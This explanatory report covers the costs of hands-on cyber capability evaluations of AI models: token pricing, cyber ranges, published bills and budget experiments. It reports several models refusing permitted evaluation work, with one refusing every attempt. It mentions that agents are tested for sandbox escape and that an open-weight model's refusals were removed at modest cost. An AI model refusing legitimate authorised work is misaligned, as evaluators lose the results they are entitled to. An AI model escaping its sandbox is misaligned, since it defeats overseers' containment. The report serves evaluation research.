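# What hands-on cyber tests of AI models cost, and who can afford to run them

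## What a hands-on cyber test consists of and what has to be paid for

A hands-on cyber test measures what an AI model achieves when it acts on a live computer system. The evaluator supplies tools and a target, such as a website with a security flaw or a small simulated company network, and records whether the model breaks in. Developers use the results to judge how much a model could help an attacker, and usually include them in the system card, the document they publish with a new model. Governments use them to track how quickly AI is becoming useful for hacking.

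An older kind of test, the static question set, grades a model's written answers to a fixed list of questions and gives the model no system to act on. It costs far less per model than a hands-on test.

### How a test runs

A language model only turns text into text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold passes the model's output to a machine as commands, returns the results to the model as text and prompts it for the next step. A model running in this loop is an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

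The simplest target is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained puzzle borrowed from security competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the set-up at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models. A secret string, the flag, sits on a vulnerable server, and the agent has to exploit the vulnerability to read it. Grading is a string match, so no person has to judge the result. But an agent that stalls one step from the flag scores zero, the same as one that never found the way in. Evaluators who want to see partial progress add checkpoints, or review the logs by hand or with a second model.

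A CTF usually runs in a container, which is an isolated software environment on a shared machine, or in several containers on a flat network, where each can connect to all the others. A cyber range is larger. *RangeFactory* (2026), a paper on building ranges automatically, defines it as an interactive network environment for carrying out and validating attacks. In a "multi-hop" range, the attacker must use a foothold on one machine to reach others in separate parts of the network. AISI runs its ranges as virtual machines on dedicated servers because containers made it hard to include Windows computers or realistic security monitoring.

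Either kind of target needs to be isolated because the model being tested issues the commands that run on it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes one setup, in which the model runs outside the sealed environment and Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, sends the model's commands in one at a time. The main worry for now is that an agent will damage infrastructure by accident, though AISI also tests whether agents can escape.

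An agent that is making no progress can keep running for a very long time, so evaluators set a limit. They may cap the hours, the spending, the number of turns (calls to the model) or the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The token budget is the number of tokens an agent may use in one attempt before the software stops it. AISI calls the token budget a key design choice that is not visible in a single headline score.

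Evaluators repeat each task and report a success rate, because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task will almost always fail a single attempt, but it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, on both CTF tasks and a cyber range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the agent made five attempts at each CTF task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the easier tasks and up to 50 million on the harder ones. It then made ten attempts at the range, "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, or a billion in total. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of the ten attempts and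 completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

AISI estimates that the same attack would take a person 20 hours. A figure like this, whether an expert's guess or a timed measurement, is called a human baseline, and it lets readers interpret a model's success rate. With baselines for many tasks, an evaluator can calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a stated success rate. For example, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

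### The static alternative

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) is a typical static test, built from practice questions for professional security and networking certificates. Each prompt contains five worked examples followed by a multiple-choice question. The model gets the point only if it picks every correct option and no wrong one. The researchers turn off the randomness in the model's output, so they can ask each question once. There is no target to host or contain, and a program grades each answer immediately.

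Static question sets take expert time to make. Experts spent over 200 hours validating the questions in *CyberMetric* (2024), whose largest version has 10,000. For the 11,050 questions of *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025), reviewing took 672 hours and corrections another 100, or roughly four minutes per question in total. After that, testing one more model costs very little, and evaluators can often reduce the cost further by dropping questions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports 100- to 200-fold reductions in computing for static tests, with almost no change in how models rank. For agent tests, the best comparable reduction was 2- to 3.5-fold, because each remaining task is still a long run.

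The cheap test, a set of graded questions, measures knowledge, but much of it is now too easy for leading models. Keppler and colleagues found that these models had perfect or near-perfect scores on two older sets of general security questions, though not on questions about particular vendors' products. Ghanem recalls that graded questions were the usual format in 2023, when AISI was designing its tests, but that the institute went more or less straight to CTFs.

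### Four cost heads and one equation

The money for a hands-on test goes to four things: model use, task writing, hosting and containment, and expert time.

Model use is the bill for tokens, or the computing cost if the evaluator runs the model on its own machines.

Writing a task includes making the target, the hidden flaw and the automatic check. The code that ties these together can be very simple. AISI's manual for Inspect defines a complete toy test, with a file, a tool, a container and a scorer, in about twenty lines. Making a target that is hard for the right reasons takes far longer. Someone also has to prove that the task can be solved. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task, and warns that if a strong model fails on every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken.

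Hosting a container can be nearly free. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists five cents per container-hour for its code-running service, after a free allowance. Ranges need whole servers and people who can keep them running, and some evaluators pay outside firms to provide both. SpecterOps, a security firm, sells ready-made and custom ranges with managed hosting, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* names AISI among the users.

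Human baselines and checks on the test itself both take expert time. Public CTF competitions provide free baselines because hundreds of people have already tried the challenges, but their solutions are often online, where a model may have seen them in training. Private tasks avoid this problem but need their own baselines. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in the suite it uses for time horizons, and relies on estimates for the rest. Checking the test means looking for runs in which the model refused to take part or a tool broke, since either can make a capable model look weak. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 run records, and many of the records AISI produces are dozens of pages long.

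These heads combine into one sum:

> Total cost = fixed cost + repeated cost for each model tested
>
> Fixed cost = tasks written + ranges built + human baselines
>
> Repeated cost per model = (tasks × attempts × cost per attempt) + hosting + staff who run and check the test

An evaluator pays the fixed costs, such as the range, once, and the repeated costs, such as attempts on the range, every time a new model arrives. The fixed costs include experts' time as authors and timed subjects, and the repeated costs include their time as checkers.

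The terms in the bracket in the last line are multiplied together, so a small cost per attempt can become a large total. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing firm Irregular, an attempt with a 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average. At that price, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 per model, and doubling the number of attempts would double the bill.

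The fixed cost per model, by contrast, falls as more models are tested. If a hypothetical suite costs $300,000 to build and $20,000 to run on each model, each result costs $80,000 with five models and $30,000 with thirty. The evaluator doesn't control how many models the suite can usefully test. That depends on when it reaches saturation, the point at which models solve nearly all of the test and it no longer distinguishes between them.

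Models can reach that point quickly. AISI's published chart for The Last Ones covers nine models, and Mythos Preview was the first to finish the range. A newer version of the same model soon finished it in six of ten attempts and completed "Cooling Tower", the only other range AISI had at the time, in three of ten. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that CTFs, too, may be close to saturation and that tests need active defenders.

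A saturated test is still of some use. AISI later ran The Last Ones on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model stalled partway through, so AISI could still use the range to place a model behind the frontier. An evaluator can also keep a suite useful for longer by limiting the token budget. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens, partly because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon. The results stay comparable across models, but AISI accepts that they understate what the newest ones can do.

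### How developers price model use

Developers that sell access to their models charge by the token, at different rates for different kinds. Input tokens are what the model reads: instructions, command results, error messages, the contents of files. Output tokens are what it writes. Cached tokens are input that the provider has already processed and stored, and can reuse at a discount. OpenAI multiplies the tokens in each category by their rate and adds up the amounts. Late-2026 list prices for two leading models, from Anthropic's price list and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, look like this:

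| US dollars per million tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| Writing input to the cache | 10.00 | 12.50 |
| Cached input | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Output | 40.00 | 50.00 |

Output tokens have the highest rate, but input tokens can make up most of an agent's bill. The model has no memory between calls, so a plain scaffold sends the whole history again each turn. If every turn adds *k* tokens, the model has read *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* turns, so the total grows with the square of the number of turns. If an attempt lasts 100 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, 300 of them written by the model, the model reads 5.05 million tokens in total, although the final history is only about 100,000 tokens long.

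At Fable 5.2's full input rate, that reading costs $40.40, and the 30,000 output tokens add $1.20. With caching, the evaluator pays the cache-writing rate once for each new stretch of history ($1.00 in total) and the cached rate each time the model rereads it ($0.99 in total). Including output, the attempt then costs $3.19 instead of $41.60. A token budget is therefore a poor guide to price unless the evaluator also reports how many tokens came from the cache.

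Cyber work can cost more than this calculation suggests. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. A network scan or a password-cracking job may run longer, and the evaluator then pays to process the history again. A one-hour cache costs $16 per million tokens to write. OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates for GPT-6 Astra once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. The choice of model can affect the cost more than these pricing rules do. AISI's figures for a 100-million-token range test run from $1.19 to about $85, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

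A static question with 500 tokens of input and a ten-token answer costs far less, under half a cent on Fable 5.2. Anthropic also halves the price for requests that can wait and be processed in bulk, which suits a list of independent questions. Its hosted agent sessions do not qualify, because each step depends on the one before.

Because some attempts fail, a successful break-in costs more on average than a single attempt. Irregular has proposed measuring this as cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If one in five of the $3.19 attempts succeeded, the cost per success would be about $16.

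### Who runs the tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, use the term "evaluation infrastructure" for what a test depends on: computing power, access to the model, test sets, tools for running and scoring, and the funding and agreements that keep these available. They call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the model's developer or the infrastructure's supplier. They say independence also requires the means to run and repeat the tests over time.

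Five kinds of organisation do this work. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models, while the other four kinds are mostly third-party evaluators, which test models they did not develop. Government institutes test on behalf of the state. Besides AISI, the best known is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which assessed GLM-5.2's cyber abilities after the model's release in June 2026. Commercial firms such as Irregular sell testing or the equipment for it. Irregular put the same model through its own hands-on suites in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Non-profits such as METR, which estimates time horizons for software tasks, and the research institute RAND test models as part of their research. University groups, such as the one in Karlsruhe behind CyberCertBench, design tests, run them on other people's models and publish the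 results as academic papers.

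## Metered bills: what published test runs have cost

Model use is the easiest of the four kinds of cost to measure, because the provider or the testing software counts every token. Several evaluators have published what they spent. A single attempt cost about 25 cents on a small web task, about $85 on a cyber range with a leading model of early 2026, and close to $100 on a few very hard challenges. A whole test costs far more, because it takes hundreds of attempts.

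### Attempts at single tasks

The $10 average for a 50-million-token attempt comes from experiments that AISI and Irregular ran on part of their private task collections, with models released up to November 2025. AISI reports that its most expensive attempt cost under $60. Irregular limited its agents to 1,000 turns instead of a number of tokens. Its attempts averaged under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. Costs vary partly because an agent stops as soon as it finds the flag, even if it has turns or tokens left.

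Attempts cost much less when the tasks are small and the limits tight. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave each model three attempts at each task in Cybench, a public set of 39 tasks from CTF hacking competitions, and in most cases stopped any attempt that reached $2.10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the tasks for $42.47 in total, or 36 cents per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76% for $94.58, or 81 cents per attempt. A dollar cap lets the evaluator calculate the maximum cost in advance, here about $246 per model, but it lowers the scores of models that would have gone on to succeed.

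Prices per success are harder to compare between papers. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.16 per solved task for GPT-5.5, but they divide the cost of all three rounds by the average number of tasks solved per round. Irregular counts every successful attempt, which would put the GPT-5.5 figure at about 39 cents.

The same team also tested models on defensive work, in which the agent searches security logs to reconstruct an attack. In the main comparison, 93 attempts cost a total of $29 to $72 per model, including outside services as well as tokens. Buying the ownership history of one internet domain cost $1.29, more than three times the average cost of a GPT-5.5 attempt on Cybench.

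Some tests need a second set of models to grade the first. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) measured whether agents could break into small web applications without giving themselves away, for example by deleting data or leaking a stolen password. A string match can confirm the break-in but not the stealth, so three judge models read the record of each attempt and voted. Eight models made 771 scored attempts at 14 tasks, with at most 50 turns each. The agents cost $283.12 and the judges $62.30, which comes to $345.42, or 45 cents per attempt. The agent cost per attempt ranged from 25 cents for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus to 71 cents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dawson and Wood calculated these costs from average token counts and list prices, so the split between models is approximate.

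*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimated budget of about $5,000, including a reserve, rather than an actual bill. The budget covers running nine models once on each of 353 tasks with each of two scaffolds, or 6,354 attempts at about 79 cents each. The agents have to find and repair flaws in code rather than break into a system, so the price is only a rough guide to what an attack test of the same size would cost.

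Dollar figures need checking against token counts, as an older study shows. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 matches of 15 minutes in which two teams of Claude Sonnet 4 agents attacked each other's machine and defended their own. It reports a total cost of $194.21, averaging $4.88 per match for one team and $3.57 for the other. The first team's reported share was $112.18, but its recorded tokens, 7.56 million read and 0.41 million written, would cost only about $29 at Anthropic's list prices of $3 and $15 per million. The dollar total also omits three of the 46 team entries, so it is useful only as a guide to the scale of the spending.

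A few later prices cover single successes. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a blog post rewritten in October 2026, collects several of them:

- In an AISI test, GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering challenge for $1.73 in under 11 minutes. An expert had needed about 12 hours.
- In a September 2026 report, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, turn the public details of a browser fix into a working attack. The model worked for eight hours, at a list price of $20.40.
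- AISI pointed a leading model at a copy of its own research platform, and the model found a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens.

These cases show what a success can cost. They are not averages, because they leave out the attempts that failed.

### Attempts at a cyber range

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) has the best published figures for the cost of range attempts. AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, again with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. An attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

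None of these four models finished the range. By late July 2026 at least five other models had finished it, but Crosley found no published price for any of their attempts. A successful attempt may cost less than a failed one because it stops early, but it may also cost more because the strongest models often have higher prices per token.

The published prices per attempt compare as follows.

| Source | Test | Limit per attempt | Cost per attempt |
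|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Private CTF tasks | 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Irregular | Private challenges | 1,000 turns | Under $1 to nearly $100 |
| AISI | Cyber range | 100 million tokens | $1.19 to $85 |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Cybench | $2.10 | $0.36 (GPT-5.5), $0.81 (Opus 4.8) |
| Dawson and Wood | Web tasks, stealth judged | 50 turns | $0.25 to $0.71, plus $0.08 for judging |
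| Luo and colleagues | Finding and repairing flaws | 2 hours | About $0.79 (budget) |
| Balassone and colleagues | Attack and defence matches | 15 minutes | $3.57 to $4.88 per team |

### Why the $12,500 estimate is too high

A much higher figure for range attempts circulated before AISI published its own. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) put AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten, without showing the calculation. Breunig argued that if models keep finding flaws for as long as someone pays, defenders have to spend more on tokens than attackers do.

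Crosley, who had repeated the figure in an April headline, later worked out where it came from. Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A budget of 100 million tokens at the output price comes to exactly $12,500, so the estimate applies that price to every token in the budget.

Most of the budget goes on rereading the history, because the scaffold resends it at every turn. On long attempts, AISI also uses compaction, which shortens the older history to fit what the model can read at once. The history then stops growing, but the model still rereads what remains hundreds of times, mostly billed at the cached rate.

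The cost of a run depends heavily on the kinds of tokens it uses. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists the May 2026 rates for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as $25 per million tokens for output, $6.25 for writing to the cache, $5 for ordinary input and $0.50 for cached input. At these rates, 100 million tokens would cost $2,500 if they were all output, $500 if they were all ordinary input and $50 if they were all cached input. AISI's figure of $85 for one attempt is closest to the cached-input cost.

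The same rates give a minimum for the share of cached tokens. An $85 attempt that uses its full budget costs $0.85 per million tokens on average. If *f* is the share of cached input, every other token costs at least $5 per million, so:

> 0.50 × *f* + 5.00 × (1 − *f*) ≤ 0.85
>
> *f* ≥ 0.92

At least 92% of the tokens must have been reread from the cache, and the real share was probably higher because the agent also wrote some output, at $25 per million tokens. AISI does not publish the breakdown, but one mix that fits is 95.5 million tokens reread from the cache, 4 million newly written to it and 0.5 million of output. For example, a run of 1,000 turns would produce this mix if the model reread 95,500 tokens, took in 4,000 new ones and wrote 500 in each turn.

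The next table applies this mix to other models' list prices. The Mythos Preview column assumes Anthropic's usual cache rates, which are 10% of the input price for reading and 125% for writing.

| US dollars per 100-million-token attempt | Opus 4.5 / 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.5 million cached tokens | 47.75 | 238.75 | 19.10 | 19.10 |
| 4 million tokens written to the cache | 25.00 | 125.00 | 20.00 | 40.00 |
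| 0.5 million output tokens | 12.50 | 62.50 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| Total | 85.25 | 426.25 | 49.10 | 79.10 |

By this estimate, an attempt with Mythos Preview cost a little over $400, about a thirtieth of Breunig's figure, and all ten cost about $4,300. Crosley's simpler calculation, which multiplies the $85 by the fivefold difference in list price, gives nearly the same result. AISI has published no price for the model, and Mythos Preview may have used its tokens differently from Opus. But even if it had written ten times as much, the attempt would have cost under $1,000, and even 100 million tokens of input with no caching would have cost $2,500.

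The last two columns show projected costs for models on sale in late 2026. Based on these projections, a range attempt with a newer Anthropic model could cost no more than one did in July. Fable 5.2's ordinary input rate is 60% higher than Opus 4.6's, but its cached rate is 60% lower, and cached tokens make up most of the budget. An attempt would cost more than the table shows if the model used more of the same token budget for reasoning.

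### Open-weight and closed models

At AISI's July prices, a range attempt with GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much as one with Opus, and an attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one seventieth as much. AISI also compared prices on its narrower tasks, counting only those that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI does not state whether these prices cover one attempt or all five, so $15.17 may be the price of five attempts, but the ratios are the same either way.

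The cheaper models did not always do the same work. GLM-5.2 got about as far through the range as Opus 4.5, which came out seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on the range it fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, so its $1.19 paid for a shorter attack.

The DeepSeek figure also depends on who runs the model. AISI calculated prices for open-weight models from the developers' advertised rates, although it had bought access from other providers, and it warns that the real cost may differ. DeepSeek's price of $1.19 for 100 million tokens is just over one cent per million, far less than evaluators paid through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. In Dawson and Wood's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 31 cents per attempt, slightly more than GLM-5.2 at 27 cents and about half as much as Opus 4.8. In the Cybench test by Kassianik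 and colleagues, it cost about 57 cents per attempt, more than GPT-5.5, even though they stopped each DeepSeek attempt at 75 cents.

A model with a low price per token can still cost more to test if it uses more tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model that is cheaper per token, cost $48.88 to run on Cybench, while GPT-5.5 cost $42.47 and solved more tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5.

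Judging by these bills, GLM-5.2 costs about half as much to test as the Claude Opus models. The seventyfold saving holds only at DeepSeek's own prices, so an evaluator that uses another provider, as AISI did, can't count on it.

### The bill for one full test

AISI's published numbers are enough for a rough estimate of what testing one model costs in tokens. Its full suite has 96 narrow tasks, and it usually makes five attempts at each task and ten at a range. At the average prices above:

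> 96 tasks × 5 attempts × $10 = $4,800
>
> 10 range attempts × $85 = $850
>
> Total = $5,650

This total is an illustration, not a published AISI bill. It combines an average from late 2025 with a range price from July 2026 and applies the 50-million-token price to every task, although AISI often gives easier tasks a much smaller budget. If every attempt at a task cost $60, the most AISI saw, the total would be $29,650. A model whose tokens cost five times as much, as Mythos Preview's did compared with Opus's, would raise the original total to about $28,000.

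The narrow tasks account for 85% of the total cost, even though one range attempt costs more than eight times as much as one task attempt. Adding a second range at the same price would raise the total by $850, while doubling the attempts at each task would raise it by $4,800.

Smaller tests cost far less. Dawson and Wood spent an average of $43 per model, including judging. Luo and colleagues' budget works out to about $280 for each combination of model and scaffold. The difference comes mainly from the price of each attempt, since a test with hundreds of short attempts can still cost less than a day of an expert's time.

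### What the bills leave out

Published bills usually cover only the attempts that produced the published results, not earlier ones or those that failed along the way. Dawson and Wood planned 560 attempts and ended with 771 usable ones, because errors at the model providers forced them to repeat whole rounds. Their $345 covers only the usable attempts. It excludes the first round with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a provider's content filter stopped 50 of 70 attempts before the agent had done anything. It also excludes two models they dropped: Claude Opus 5, which refused the work, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which failed to take a single step in 87% of its attempts.

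Refusals can make a test look cheap. Kassianik and colleagues paid only $1.55 for 117 attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol because the model refused 106 of them. It scored 9%. They ran the test again after OpenAI verified their account, and the model scored 87%. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, at a cost of $1.64, so that run measured the model's safeguards and not its hacking ability.

An evaluator can remove an open-weight model's refusals, but this adds to the cost. Crosley cites an Anthropic report on GLM-5.3 in which a team with no experience of this work did it using about 2,200 hours of processor time, worth roughly $4,400. The report estimated that an experienced team would spend $1,200. Both sums are large compared with most of the bills above.

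Tuning the scaffold also takes trial runs. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models in its July comparison, and thinks its results slightly understate those models' abilities because of this. Luo and colleagues ran every model with two standard scaffolds, which doubled the number of attempts. The choice of scaffold made little difference for the best model, GLM-5.3, which fully repaired 27% of the tasks with one and 28% with the other, but an evaluator would have to pay for both sets of runs to find that out.

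None of these bills includes staff costs. Balassone and colleagues had to step in when their agents got stuck, and they read the match logs by hand to see which attacks had worked. In Luo and colleagues' project, security experts rated the quality of the tasks and settled 41 cases where two automated judges disagreed about a repair. AISI's exercise on its own platform used under £1,000 in tokens overall, according to Crosley, but its most experienced engineers had to pick out the important findings from one part of the work.

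Kassianik and colleagues also leave out hosting costs, which include the cluster of machines that ran their targets, the system that held the security logs, and storage. This omission may not matter much for small targets. Luo and colleagues budgeted for 6,354 attempts, each of which could last up to two hours, for a total of at most 12,708 container-hours. At the five cents per hour Anthropic charges for its own containers, that would add about $635 to a $5,000 budget. Ranges need larger machines, for which there is no comparable public rate.

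Finally, nearly all of these figures rest on list prices, which not everyone pays. Anthropic may offer discounts to high-volume customers. It charges 10% more to keep processing in the United States on recent models, and double the normal rate for a faster version of Fable 5.2, which an evaluator with a few days before a release might want. A developer testing its own model pays for computing instead of tokens. This probably costs less than the list price, which normally also has to cover research, staff and profit. However, the developer can't use those processors for customers or training during the test. The $5,650 in the example is therefore closer to what an outside evaluator would pay than to what the same test would cost the model's developer.

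## Experiments on spending limits: why good measurement is getting dearer

The cost of a test depends heavily on when the evaluator stops each attempt. Until recently, a low spending limit did little harm, because a model that had not solved a task early usually lost track of what it had tried or could not recover from a mistake. Extra tokens only added to the cost. In several 2026 experiments that raised the limit on the same cyber tasks, newer models kept solving tasks well past the point where evaluators used to stop them.

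### Success at larger budgets

AISI and Irregular ran the first of these experiments, the March 2026 study that produced the $10 average for a 50-million-token attempt. Evaluators can study many token limits with one long attempt, because the log records how many tokens the agent had used when it found the flag. From this they can work out which successes a lower limit would have prevented.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget:

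> success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(token budget)

Here *b* is the gain from each doubling of the token budget. Going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens adds about as many successes as going from 25 million to 50 million, but the second step costs up to ten times as much. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

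In a later paper covering more models, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed ten models' results on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks, with five attempts per model at each task. They measured how fast success was still growing at the 50-million-token limit, and counted a model as still improving if a tenfold larger budget would add at least one percentage point at that rate. The threshold is low, but all ten models met it, so none of their scores is a ceiling. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the 100-million-token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled, while Mythos Preview had levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

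More tokens do not improve results on every test. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled a budget of about 16 million tokens and gained only 0.3 percentage points. Kassianik and colleagues found that success on Cybench rose unevenly with spending, while a larger budget did not meaningfully improve results on their defensive test. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

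The scaffold can affect results more than the token limit does. *AgentXploit* (2026) compares OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a purpose-built pair of agents at breaking into AI-agent software. Quadrupling Codex's token limit raised its success rate from 38.4% to 45.8%. The purpose-built agents reached 59.3%, compared with 46.3% for Codex with the same limit per task. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold in their main experiment, and the cyber data came from a similar set-up, so a better scaffold might have produced higher curves.

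Readers often can't tell which limit applied to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the five non-cyber benchmarks in their study, and 42 of them gave no token limit.

### Longer horizons and a faster trend

The budget also changes estimates of how quickly models are improving. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), AISI calculated 80% time horizons on its cyber tasks at different budgets. The doubling times in the last row come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

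| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| 80% horizon at the frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| Doubling time of the frontier horizon | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

Across models released over the past year, the horizon doubles about 1.6 times as fast with a budget of 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million. This is because newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low limit holds them back more than it does older ones. When Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, reran one model's failed tasks with 10 million tokens, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

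The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described the suite earlier in the year, its longest task took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. The July estimates also rely on a penalised fit, a statistical method that gives a finite horizon even when a model solves nearly everything, but whose results depend more on its assumptions.

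### How token needs grow with task length

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. To measure the relationship, AISI took the human time for each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, and compared it with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve that task. The result is a power law:

> tokens needed ≈ *c* × (human time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

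A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if *k* is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if *k* is 0.7. These are minimum figures, since a typical successful attempt uses more tokens than the most efficient one. Tasks that no agent has solved are missing from the data, and they may well need more tokens than the fit predicts.

AISI's rule of thumb is steeper than its formula. Under the rule, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so even with *k* = 1 the formula gives about 40 times as many tokens, while the rule of thumb gives about a thousand times as many. The two would roughly agree if AISI's exponent describes human time as a function of tokens, which would put *k* between 1.0 and about 1.4. AISI has not yet published the full analysis.

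This makes it hard to say how long a task needing a billion tokens would take a person. The rule of thumb gives about a week. The Last Ones implies a longer time. It is a 20-hour task for an expert, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A billion is 33 times as many, which at *k* = 1 corresponds to about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks, which falls between the two estimates.

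No one has published the bill for a cyber test made up of such tasks, but AISI's range prices allow an estimate. At the Claude Opus price of about $85 for 100 million tokens, or 85 cents per million:

> 1 billion tokens × $0.85 per million = $850 per attempt
>
> 20 tasks × 10 attempts × $850 = $170,000

That is about 30 times the $5,650 estimated for running AISI's current suite and one range on one model. The higher figure is based on every attempt using its full budget, so a model that often succeeds would cost less to test. The total would be $92,000 at GLM-5.2's price and $2,380 at DeepSeek's own price for V4-Pro, a weaker model.

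### Why ten attempts are not many

An evaluator could cut that bill by making fewer attempts, but even ten leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate (Wilson's method) runs from about 11% to 60%.

Some real results rest on too few attempts to show which model is better. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while the first version and GPT-5.5 each finished it in 3 of 10. The confidence interval for 6 in 10 is about 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 3 in 10. If the two Mythos Preview versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement.

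More attempts narrow the interval only slowly. The standard error of a success rate *p* after *n* attempts is:

> √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Because *n* is under a square root, halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many attempts. With 12 successes in 40 attempts, the interval is still 18% to 45%. At $850 per attempt, going from 10 attempts to 40 raises the price of one task from $8,500 to $34,000, and the price of all 20 tasks to $680,000.

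A run of failures is just as hard to interpret. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 28%, which matters if the test is meant to show that the model cannot do something dangerous.

The average over a large suite is more precise, because chance errors on different tasks partly cancel out. With five attempts at each of AISI's 96 tasks (480 in all), chance variation moves the average by at most about 4.5 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. But extra attempts do not make up for a shortage of tasks. The upper end of AISI's time-horizon estimates has been based on six long tasks, and repeating those six a hundred times would reveal little about performance on other long tasks.

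Repeated runs multiply the cost of other agent tests too. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000 with one run per configuration. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs per configuration would cost about $320,000.

### Cost per success as a guide to the budget

Evaluators also need a rule for how long each attempt should last. Irregular's cost per success offers one.

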